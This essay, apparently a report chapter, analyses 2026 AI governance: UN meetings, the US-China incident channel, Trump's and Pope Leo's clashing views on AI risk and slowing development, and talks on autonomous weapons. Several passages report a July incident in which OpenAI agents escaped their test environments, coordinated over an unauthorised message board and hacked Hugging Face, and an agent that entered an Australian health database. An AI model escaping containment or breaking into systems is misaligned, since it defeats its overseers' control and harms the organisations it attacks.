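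Many speakers at the Dialogue wanted an inclusive system of global AI governance, but the meeting had no power to adopt a position for its participants, and the governments accepted no new commitments. Xinhua, China's state news agency, made the outcome sound firmer than it was by reporting that the Dialogue itself had "called for" such a system.

The statements differed even on basic terms. The EJIL: Talk! article, by three legal scholars, found that the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, never mentioned human rights, dignity or freedom. Human rights were also missing from the statements of Japan, Türkiye and a group of governments, founded by China and Zambia, that promotes AI skills in poorer countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law. The article also found few proposals for a forum that could stop AI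 from becoming a threat to peace.

They saw a realistic chance of commitments only on universal access to AI, along with help for governments that want to set conditions on it. Leo's encyclical, published six weeks before the meeting, also asks for universal access, but developing countries were asking the UN for fairer access to technology long before he became pope. If the encyclical had influenced their statements, the bloc's text would probably include the word "dignity", the idea from which Leo derives nearly everything else.

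Participants came closer to Leo's encyclical when they asked, in Xinhua's paraphrase, for a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, much as he had in paragraph 106. Some speakers had probably read him, but AI policy specialists had been making the same complaint about ethical principles for years, often citing the Rome Call as an example.

The Holy See was cautious that week. Cardinal Parolin sent a message on Leo's behalf to the UN's AI for Good summit, a larger and more technical event also meeting in Geneva. He assured participants of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue" and said the encyclical had grown partly out of troubling accounts of the misuse of algorithms, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*. In the passages the paper quoted, he did not ask for a treaty or any particular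 rule. A year earlier, his message to the same summit had encouraged coordinated global governance of AI.

The Holy See may have chosen a softer message deliberately. It had just set out its views at length in the encyclical, and its diplomats were more likely to be useful as hosts and go-betweens if they did not begin by taking sides. The softer message also gave the American government nothing to answer. American officials had already stated their position in February, and they restated it more sharply in September.

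### September in New York

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). OpenAI's release of ChatGPT two months after the earlier debate probably accounts for much of the increase. Days before the session opened, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with climate change and inequality.

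Guterres asked governments to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. President Macron wanted public authorities to be able to audit AI models without depending on "a handful of private actors". Trump answered that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He called AI "super intelligence", the name his administration now prefers.

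The next day, 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the council's first meeting specifically on the safety of the most capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control. French diplomats argued that the subject fell within the council's responsibility for peace and security because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

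Shortly before the meeting, the scientific panel published a brief on a July incident in which a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The brief was perhaps the panel's first practical contribution, since it gave diplomats a common account of a technical failure inside an American company's tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

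Four people briefed the council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised their requests:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe.
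- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways to verify them.
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, proposed making companies share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against frightening stories about AI and against leaving its power to a few companies and countries.

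Three of the four run AI companies, which helps explain the emphasis on standards, testing and reporting, measures that large developers can accept. Nobody asked the council for the general treaty Francis had wanted or the ban on superintelligence Bengio had supported a year earlier. Amodei's first proposal was the most likely to appeal to Washington, because Trump had offered in 2025 to use AI to help enforce the biological weapons ban.

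Kratsios then told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. This was slightly less absolute than his 2025 speech to the council, in which he rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI. He now accepted that governments would discuss AI at the UN, but tried to limit what the discussion could lead to. The council took no decision, and the United States could have vetoed a binding one.

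Religious and civil-society pressure may have contributed to the tone of these speeches. Guterres has long talked about accountability and human control in language that campaigners and the Vatican also use. But delegates had more immediate reasons to talk about AI that week, when newspapers were full of reports about rogue agents and some industry leaders were asking for a slower pace. Neither the General Assembly debate nor the council meeting produced a text that anyone could have influenced.

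### China's position, and the trouble it causes the Vatican

China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China has supported each UN step toward such oversight. In July 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution, backed by the Biden administration, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. It also voted for the scientific panel in February 2026.

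Song Haitao, one of two Chinese members of the panel, said in Geneva that computing power and the most capable models are concentrated in a few places, so poorer countries lack the means to test AI systems, audit their safety or help write standards. Wang and Chen (2026), reporting in Chinese for Xinhua, wrote that he also claimed China was using the UN to fill this gap and that openly available models let poorer countries adapt AI to local needs.

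Much of this is true, and it also serves Beijing's interests. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so countries that follow Song's advice are likely to use them. Developing countries hold a large majority in the General Assembly, where China has more support on this subject than the United States does. Since the two UN bodies exclude military AI and cannot inspect anyone, China gives up almost nothing by supporting them. Its votes are therefore weak evidence that it would accept real limits on its own laboratories.

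This makes the Vatican's position harder to defend in Washington. Leo and the Chinese government both want the UN to have a role in AI and poorer countries to have access to AI. An American official who believes that China uses UN bodies to spread its standards, as the AI Action Plan argued in 2025, can easily conclude that the pope is unintentionally helping Beijing. Reagan's staff seem to have had a similar suspicion about the American bishops in 1982.

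American conservatives also had older doubts about the Vatican's dealings with China. In 2018 the Holy See signed an agreement with Beijing on appointing bishops, which has been renewed several times, most recently in 2024. Mike Pompeo, then Trump's secretary of state, argued in 2020 that the agreement endangered the Vatican's moral authority. The Holy See still has no diplomatic relations with Beijing and recognises Taiwan instead, but critics of the agreement seldom dwell on this.

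The Vatican's position on AI differs in substance from China's. The Vatican wants regulation to protect human dignity, and its departments warned in January 2025 that governments could turn AI surveillance against believers, a warning that fits Chinese practice fairly well. The statement that China joined in Geneva mentioned neither dignity nor human rights. Pope Leo could make the difference clearer by naming the governments he has in mind when he criticises surveillance, but doing so might put Catholics in China at risk.

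So far this seems to be more a danger for the Vatican than an accusation officials have made. David Sacks attacked the encyclical's proposals in May by warning about government power in general, and Devan Patel even hoped that the Holy See would help the United States against Chinese technology. Campaign groups have a similar difficulty, but those that want verified limits on the most capable models can answer it better by pointing out that verification exists because nobody trusts China's word.

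### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

Three days after Trump's speech to the General Assembly, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US government made an AI agreement with China, the country it most distrusted. They promised to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two official versions of the agreement, which differ mostly in wording. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later named more subjects he expected the talks to cover.

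| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing models before release | Expected, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |
| Human control over important decisions | Expected, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |

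Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House had announced an agreement between Trump and Xi to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government continued to write "AI". Given this difference, the two sides may also disagree on what counts as an incident.

In November, the US and Chinese governments had still not publicly explained who would staff the channel, which events they would have to report, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. He worried that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

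In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Officers on both sides knew what such an incident was, but AI incidents can be harder to identify. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer network might be malfunctioning, as OpenAI's agents were, or working for a criminal or a spy, and the company that built it may not know for days. A government might also hesitate to report an incident that revealed how capable its companies' models had become.

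Even so, the channel could be useful. If an American agent had broken into a Chinese ministry in June instead of an Australian database, a quick call might have prevented a crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an attempt to make relations more durable (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the two sides might begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information.

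It is unclear which government proposed the arrangement. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations just before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent has been the arrangement's main public advocate on the American side. It therefore looks like the work of trade negotiators and Treasury officials who were already worried about cyberattacks on banks. The idea was not new, since the two governments had held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

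Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked the Security Council for some form of incident reporting on 23 September, the day Xi's visit began. Their speeches came too late to have prompted the talks, which were already under way, though the three had been making similar requests for some time. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the pope or any religious group had a part in the talks. They were an example of the diplomacy between rival powers that Leo had asked for, but the two governments left out the UN and the smaller countries he wanted to include.

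Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Trump said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition",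 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What is planned for May 2027

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science and technology for development. The scientific panel is due to present its second yearly report there. Participants will discuss the same subjects as in Geneva, including human rights, human oversight and ways to make different countries' rules compatible. The meeting will again end with a summary by its chairs, rather than a text that the United States could block or campaigners could amend.

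Moving the talks to New York could affect who attends. The United States must normally admit people on UN business, but in 2025 it refused visas to Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the General Assembly. Campaigners from poorer countries may also find an American visa harder to get than a Swiss one. The Holy See will not have this difficulty because it has a permanent mission in the city.

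The more consequential meeting will be the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, promised for the session that begins in September 2027. Governments could use the review to give the panel or the Dialogue a larger role. Bengio's shared definition of an AI incident would be a sensible place to start, since the American and Chinese officials running the new channel also need one. The red-lines campaign's deadline for an international agreement is the end of 2026, several months before the session begins.

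## Trump, Leo and the call to slow AI, September to December 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for AI development to slow down. Trump had postponed an order on AI testing in May after the industry objected, but now some of its best-known executives wanted more from the government than he was willing to give. Pope Leo agreed with much of their warning, but he had spent the spring telling governments not to leave such decisions to companies.

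### The companies' request

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In early September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to *Aboard Papal Plane From France* (2026) in The Tablet, a Brooklyn Catholic newspaper. Such figures are personal judgements, because nobody has the data to calculate them.

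On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. His two main reasons, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), were that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

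Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported him within days. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that the companies would need the government's help to coordinate internationally. The executives were asking for something that only governments could arrange, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and a country that does so has the same problem with other countries.

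They did not want AI development to stop. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause and proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require them to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, had called for a prohibition with no fixed end.

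David Sacks, Trump's adviser, thought the companies were acting out of self-interest. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or manipulation of public opinion, connected to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. Open-source models are free to download, so they threaten companies that charge for access. Sacks later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

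The suspicion is reasonable, because a delay that applied to everyone would help today's leaders stay ahead. But most of Amodei's proposals would fall on the companies with the strongest models, including his own. Share prices fell on the Monday after his first essay, so investors evidently did not expect the industry to profit from a slowdown.

### Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump replied on Monday, 14 September, with six posts on his social network, Truth Social. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the fear that AI would destroy the world was "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers".

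Trump made two arguments alongside the insults. One was that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The day before the posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article describing AI as "the main battleground for global technological competition". Chen singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. A government that fears American models would probably welcome an American slowdown, as Trump suspected, but it would also have a reason to accept limits on both countries, which Altman hoped to arrange.

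Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticize their business sense, but executives who ask for rules that would hurt them are more likely to believe their own warnings. His argument also conflicts with the claim by Sacks, and by Vice-President Vance before him in Paris, that large companies ask for regulation because they expect to gain from it. Either argument could be true of a particular rule, but not both.

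Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Even while dismissing other guardrails, he accepted that an AI company might do harm and that the government should sometimes intervene, but he did not want a law to specify when.

Later that day Trump called Jensen Huang of Nvidia during a live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told an audience of thousands that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu argued that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him credit for it. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits posts in which he mentioned AI alongside his personal grievances.

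### Leo's answer on the flight from France

On 28 September Leo flew back to Rome after four days in France, where he had complained at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, that people celebrate AI while discarding human dignity. On the plane, a journalist asked him what the United States and China should do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. Leo said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. But he thought people should take experts' concerns seriously and did not consider them "fake news" invented for financial or other benefit.

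"Hoax" and "fake news" are accusations of dishonesty, and Leo responded that the researchers were sincere. He did not say that they were right about the danger, or how likely he thought it was. A person can accept that the researchers are sincere and still believe they are badly mistaken.

News organisations presented Leo's answer as a rebuke to Trump, whom Leo did not name. It contradicted Trump, but the remark about financial benefit fits Huang at least as well. *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Huang had suggested earlier in September that the panic was a way for cybersecurity companies to find new business. Leo also criticised "the head of Nvidia" directly. He had just read that Huang claimed to have found a way to put guardrails into AI, and he pointed out that the same man wanted no limits and no government regulation.

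Leo proposed that political leaders, the heads of AI companies and social organisations meet to discuss "what is happening already and what could be down the road". He also mentioned the Vatican's own commission on AI, whose first job was to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City and study its risks and benefits, according to *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* (Peterson, 2026). The Tablet reported Leo as saying that people in many fields had contacted the Vatican since the encyclical, and that the Vatican was studying how to keep AI from becoming able to "destroy humanity".

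That sentence went further than *Magnifica Humanitas*, which reviewers had criticised for ignoring the possibility of people losing control of AI. It appears to be Leo's clearest public acknowledgement of that danger. But he said it in reply to a question at a press conference, and such remarks carry much less weight in the Church than an encyclical.

The closest the White House came to a reply was that same day, when an official told Lotz that by "hoax" Trump meant the Democrats' use of AI fears to win votes before the midterm elections. Trump had written that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, so the official was narrowing his claim in a way that would let the administration admit some danger without contradicting him. Trump had attacked Leo by name over Iran in April, but he does not seem to have answered him this time.

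### What Leo has said about a pause

Wysocki (2026) writes in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that Leo "was talking about an 'A.I. pause' long before this recent pandemonium". ABC News also reported that he had called for a slowdown in his encyclical. Both descriptions are only loosely accurate, because Leo defends slower adoption of AI in some cases in the encyclical but does not ask companies to stop training new models.

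Leo has not spoken against a pause either. On the plane, he could easily have endorsed the companies' request, which was two weeks old and widely reported, but he suggested a meeting instead. Christian (2026) reported in *Experts* that two other Catholics, both specialists in AI, had said the calls for a slowdown were worth heeding.

Leo's speeches in August suggest why a pause may not be his main interest. On 21 August he told the International Catholic Legislators Network, a group of Catholic officeholders, to be vigilant "lest innovation become another vehicle for ideological or economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). He meant that poorer countries might come to depend on richer ones for AI. He also described "a subtle form of domination" in which algorithms determine whom the public sees, online platforms shape debate without accountability,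 and employers put efficiency ahead of workers' dignity.

A slowdown would not necessarily help with any of this. If every leading company waited 90 days between models, a government in a poor country would still be renting AI from the same few suppliers, and it might have fewer alternatives if the rules discouraged free models. Leo has not discussed this difficulty. In August he proposed the same remedies as in the encyclical, in nearly the same words. The main difference was that he was addressing people who could write laws.

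A week later Leo spoke to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, which studies public administration. He called it a serious problem that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", as Hale (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*. His objection is to how people use AI, so it would apply even to a model that never improved.

### October and November

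On 4 October, less than three weeks after his "hoax" posts, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump saw AI mainly as a matter of national security. He had taken the same approach in his June order, which had the National Security Agency decide which models to review. A task force also leaves the president in charge and needs no new law, so creating one did not contradict what he had written about a strong president.

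In early November, around the midterm elections, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). In September he had put the word in scornful quotation marks.

On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). On the same day he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, that "minimum guardrails" would be good. The statements are compatible if guardrails are limits that presidents agree between themselves and regulation is rules that a legislature or an international body imposes. On that reading, Trump had changed his mind about whether AI was dangerous, or at least about whether to admit it, but not about who should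 control it.

### The Nobel laureates and the 20% figure

On 2 December, Leo received participants in the World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, which was meeting in Rome to discuss nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. In *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace*, Leo XIV (2026) asked them to extend their work for peace to the responsible development and use of AI. He quoted his encyclical's description of AI as a valuable aid that requires attention. He said the laureates could help ensure that technical progress served human dignity and did not become an instrument of "division, domination, or violence".

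Leo did not mention extinction, loss of control or a pause. That week's warning about extinction came from Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1910. At a press conference on 1 December, Gerson cited experts who saw "up to a 20% risk that AI could destroy humanity", according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026). The article's headline was about the pope, and its summary line quoted the 20% figure without naming Gerson, so a reader who saw only those could easily attribute the figure to Leo.

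Leo's prepared speech was milder than his answer on the plane. This may be because the speech was a short greeting to guests, which is a poor place to announce a new position. But the main evidence that he takes the risk of extinction seriously is still one reply to a reporter.

### Where the two men differ

| Subject | Trump | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September; spoke of "bad elements" to manage by November | Wants people to take expert warnings seriously, without panic |
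| Speed | Opposes a slowdown | Supports slower adoption in some cases; has taken no position on pausing the training of models |
| China | Sees a race that the United States must win, but has agreed to talks with Xi | Wants to free AI from competition for dominance; named neither country when asked about both |
| Company power | Attacks executives who ask for regulation, and is friendly with those who do not | Considers the companies too powerful and wants independent oversight of them |
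| International rules | Rejects global control; accepts direct arrangements with China | Wants negotiated rules and a role for a reformed United Nations |

Trump and Leo were much closer on risk in November than in September. Neither was predicting catastrophe, and both said somebody had to manage the dangers. They are also closer on speed than the headlines suggest, because Leo has not asked for the kind of halt Trump refuses.

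Trump and Leo still disagree sharply about company power, although both have criticised technology executives. Trump attacked Amodei for wanting regulation, while Leo criticised Huang for opposing it. Trump judges the executives largely by whether they support his policy. Leo objects to the power they hold, and would still object if their opinions changed. Amodei's plan would satisfy Leo's demand for outside scrutiny better than anything Trump has proposed, but it would still leave a few companies building the models.

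China is the hardest subject for Leo. Asked what the United States and China should do, he said only that it would be irresponsible to "close our eyes" to the danger. He did not address Trump's argument that China would keep developing AI if America slowed down. Altman and Amodei tried to answer it by asking for governments to coordinate. Leo's neutrality may keep him useful as a host for talks, but it makes him less persuasive to Americans who think the race with China is the deciding issue.

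### Why Trump's tone changed

The most famous dangerous incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, came too early to be the explanation, since Trump called the danger a hoax two months later. Later news may have mattered more. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database, an incident that was harder to blame on the Democrats because it embarrassed an allied government. Lotz also described mounting reports of agents misbehaving.

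The companies' leaders had better access to Trump than anyone else. On Sunday 27 September, less than two weeks after mocking Amodei, Trump said he planned to have dinner with him that night. Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, were due to meet technology executives on 29 September, five days before Trump announced the task force. The timing is consistent with the executives having influenced that decision, but access does not guarantee influence. Altman met Trump in Dallas the week before the "hoax" posts, apparently without softening them.

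The talks with Xi may also have contributed. During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security, ABC News reported. If they create one, someone on the American side will have to decide what counts as an incident and whether to report it, which an intelligence-led task force could do. The task force's name also uses the term that Trump had been urging Xi to adopt. Discussing such warnings with China also makes it difficult to tell other governments that the danger is imaginary.

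Trump also faced pressure from voters. Americans in both parties were objecting to data centres because of their effects on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills, ABC News reported, and AI had become a major issue in the midterm campaign. The White House official's reply to Leo suggests that Trump's staff saw the safety debate in those terms too. Electoral pressure explains the November remark about guardrails better than it explains the October announcement, because voters angry about electricity bills were not asking for an intelligence task force.

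Leo spoke six days before Trump announced the task force, but nothing public connects the two events. Leo had also asked for social organisations to be involved and for oversight independent of those in power, whereas Trump gave the job to a member of his own administration. Leo may have added slightly to the pressure Trump already felt from several sources. The executives and the talks with China are more convincing causes, because both involved Trump personally in the three weeks when his tone changed.

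### Posts, press conferences and concessions

Trump chooses when to speak and does not need a reporter to reach the public. He can post six times in a day, repeat one word until it becomes the headline, and then phone a friendly executive in front of an audience. This works well for telling supporters which side to take but poorly for explaining policy, and two weeks later his staff had to supply a meaning for "hoax".

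Leo relies on speeches and journalists' questions. Christopher Hale of Letters from Leo told Gioino that "no one reads a 200-page encyclical", so a pope reveals it in parts over weeks and months. The August speech to legislators did this, but on the plane a journalist chose the subject, and more than 80 journalists were listening. In 23 minutes Leo also took questions on sexual abuse, housing in Spain, the far right in Europe and assisted dying. Much of the American coverage was about Trump.

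Supporters can also distort Leo's message. Hale wrote in a headline that Leo had told the world's governments to stop entrusting human lives to AI, but Leo only described a problem in the sentence Hale quoted. Hale also argued that religious language can make a left-wing criticism of the technology industry mainstream in the United States. Research on *Laudato Si'* gives some reason to doubt this. Li and colleagues found that conservative Catholics who knew of that encyclical tended to trust the pope less on climate change. AI may be different, because conservatives such as Steve Bannon already wanted stricter rules. But if people come to see the question as Leo against Trump, some of those conservatives may feel they have to choose between the two.

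A public quarrel can make it harder for a president to give way, particularly one who has called the other side traitors. Trump made this harder still by comparing the AI warnings to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, subjects on which he has never conceded anything. Yet he softened his language within weeks. He could do so easily because "guardrails" has no fixed meaning and he never had to say that Amodei or the pope had been right.

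Leo made it easier for Trump to engage by not naming him and by asking for a conversation, which Trump could join without endorsing any rules. Accepting a law with independent inspectors would be a much larger concession, because it would limit Trump's own discretion as well as the companies. Friendlier language from the Vatican is unlikely to persuade him to accept those limits.

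## Military AI and the talks on autonomous weapons

Trump and Leo mostly argue about AI in speeches and interviews. On autonomous weapons, however, their diplomats sit in the same formal talks, because the United States and the Holy See both belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Holy See wants a ban on machines that choose people as targets. No American president has agreed to one. Biden's diplomats did vote for UN resolutions on the subject, but Trump's voted against the latest. On 21 November 2026 the convention's members gave themselves two years to draft rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

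### Talks that any member can stop

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Most of its rules are in protocols, which bind only the states that accept them. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people. Campaigners often cite it because governments agreed on it before such lasers were in wide use, and the United States eventually joined. The precedent is encouraging but limited, since armies could easily do without blinding lasers but could use autonomy in almost any drone, ship or missile.

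The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, a rule that weakened its limits on landmines in 1996. The Holy See is a full member, so it has a say in these decisions that it lacks in the UN General Assembly. This is of limited help, because a right to object is most useful to a government that wants to prevent a treaty.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign launched in April 2013, and that November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold talks, which began in May 2014. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reported that the talks had produced "no substantive outcome" and blamed a handful of military powers, notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, for exploiting the consensus rule. Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) had also complained of resistance, naming the United States, Britain and Russia.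 Human Rights Watch and the Holy See both wanted a treaty, which the American and Russian governments openly opposed.

The campaigners want rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require meaningful human control over the others. In October 2023 Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly asked for new international law. Guterres wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023).

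### What the Holy See wants to prohibit

The Holy See has been asking the convention's members to ban autonomous weapons for more than a decade, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). It usually asks for a moratorium on developing and using the weapons while governments negotiate, followed by a binding agreement. The Holy See Mission (2025) requested both at the UN in September 2025, and had earlier supported Guterres's 2026 deadline.

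The Holy See's main argument is about who decides to kill. Its representative Daniel Pacho said in February 2026 that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, human moral judgement disappears from the fighting, "as does the burden of responsibility". This argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reported that Pacho also expected such weapons to lower the threshold for conflict.

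Popes have tended to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in general. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's envoy in Geneva, repeated Francis's call for such a ban in August 2024 (Watkins 2024, *Holy See*). The position paper that the Holy See submitted to the November 2026 conference was more precise. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it asked for a prohibition on systems that target people and on those likely to cause "accidental human casualties", with governments regulating the rest.

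This is close to the campaigners' two tiers, and it would allow a machine that shoots down incoming missiles. The wording on accidental casualties is much stricter. The laws of war allow an attack that will probably kill some civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's wording might let a commander order a strike with a piloted aircraft but forbid the same strike with an autonomous one. This distinction is consistent with the view that only a person can weigh lives, but few armed forces would accept it.

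The paper also revived Vatican diplomats' 2021 proposal for an international organisation to oversee AI development. On this subject, the Holy See's diplomats have asked more of governments than the encyclical does.

### Paragraphs 197 to 200 of the encyclical

In paragraph 197 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes that autonomous weapons are becoming easier to deploy, which makes war more "feasible" and less subject to human control. According to PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*, he considers this contrary to the principle that armed force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence.

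Leo argues in paragraph 198 that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and seeing another human being as a person, so it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to AI. "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable," he adds. He also expects AI to make wars quicker to start and more impersonal, because it turns defence into the prediction of threats and victims into data.

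In paragraph 200 he sets three conditions for any military use of AI, which USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises:

- a human being must be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility, so investigators must be able to trace who made each decision;
- control of lethal force must stay with people who are aware of what they are doing, and commanders may not hand it to an automated process;
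- governments must build a shared international framework that restrains the arms race and protects civilians and the infrastructure they depend on.

These are the most practical paragraphs in the encyclical. A defence ministry could write the first two conditions into its own rules without waiting for a treaty. The rules would require records of what a system recommended, what the operator knew and how long the operator had to decide.

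Leo also called the theory of just war "outdated" in the encyclical. AFP's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had recently appealed to that theory. The position paper for Geneva avoided the question of when war is justified by relying on the laws of war, which bind an army whether or not its cause is just. A government could therefore accept the paper's proposals and still disagree with the pope about when it may go to war.

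### American policy from Obama to Trump

The Defense Department adopted its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 under President Obama. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review certain systems before the armed forces develop or field them. It does not forbid autonomous weapons, and the department decides what level of judgment is appropriate. Biden's officials revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

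American diplomats have opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons under both Republican and Democratic administrations. In Trump's first term they argued in Geneva that existing law was sufficient and that autonomy could help spare civilians. In 2021 Biden's diplomats proposed a non-binding code of conduct, and in 2023 they launched a political declaration on responsible military AI, which other governments could endorse without taking on legal duties.

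The two presidents differed more at the General Assembly, where Austria and its partners have proposed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table also includes two related subjects.

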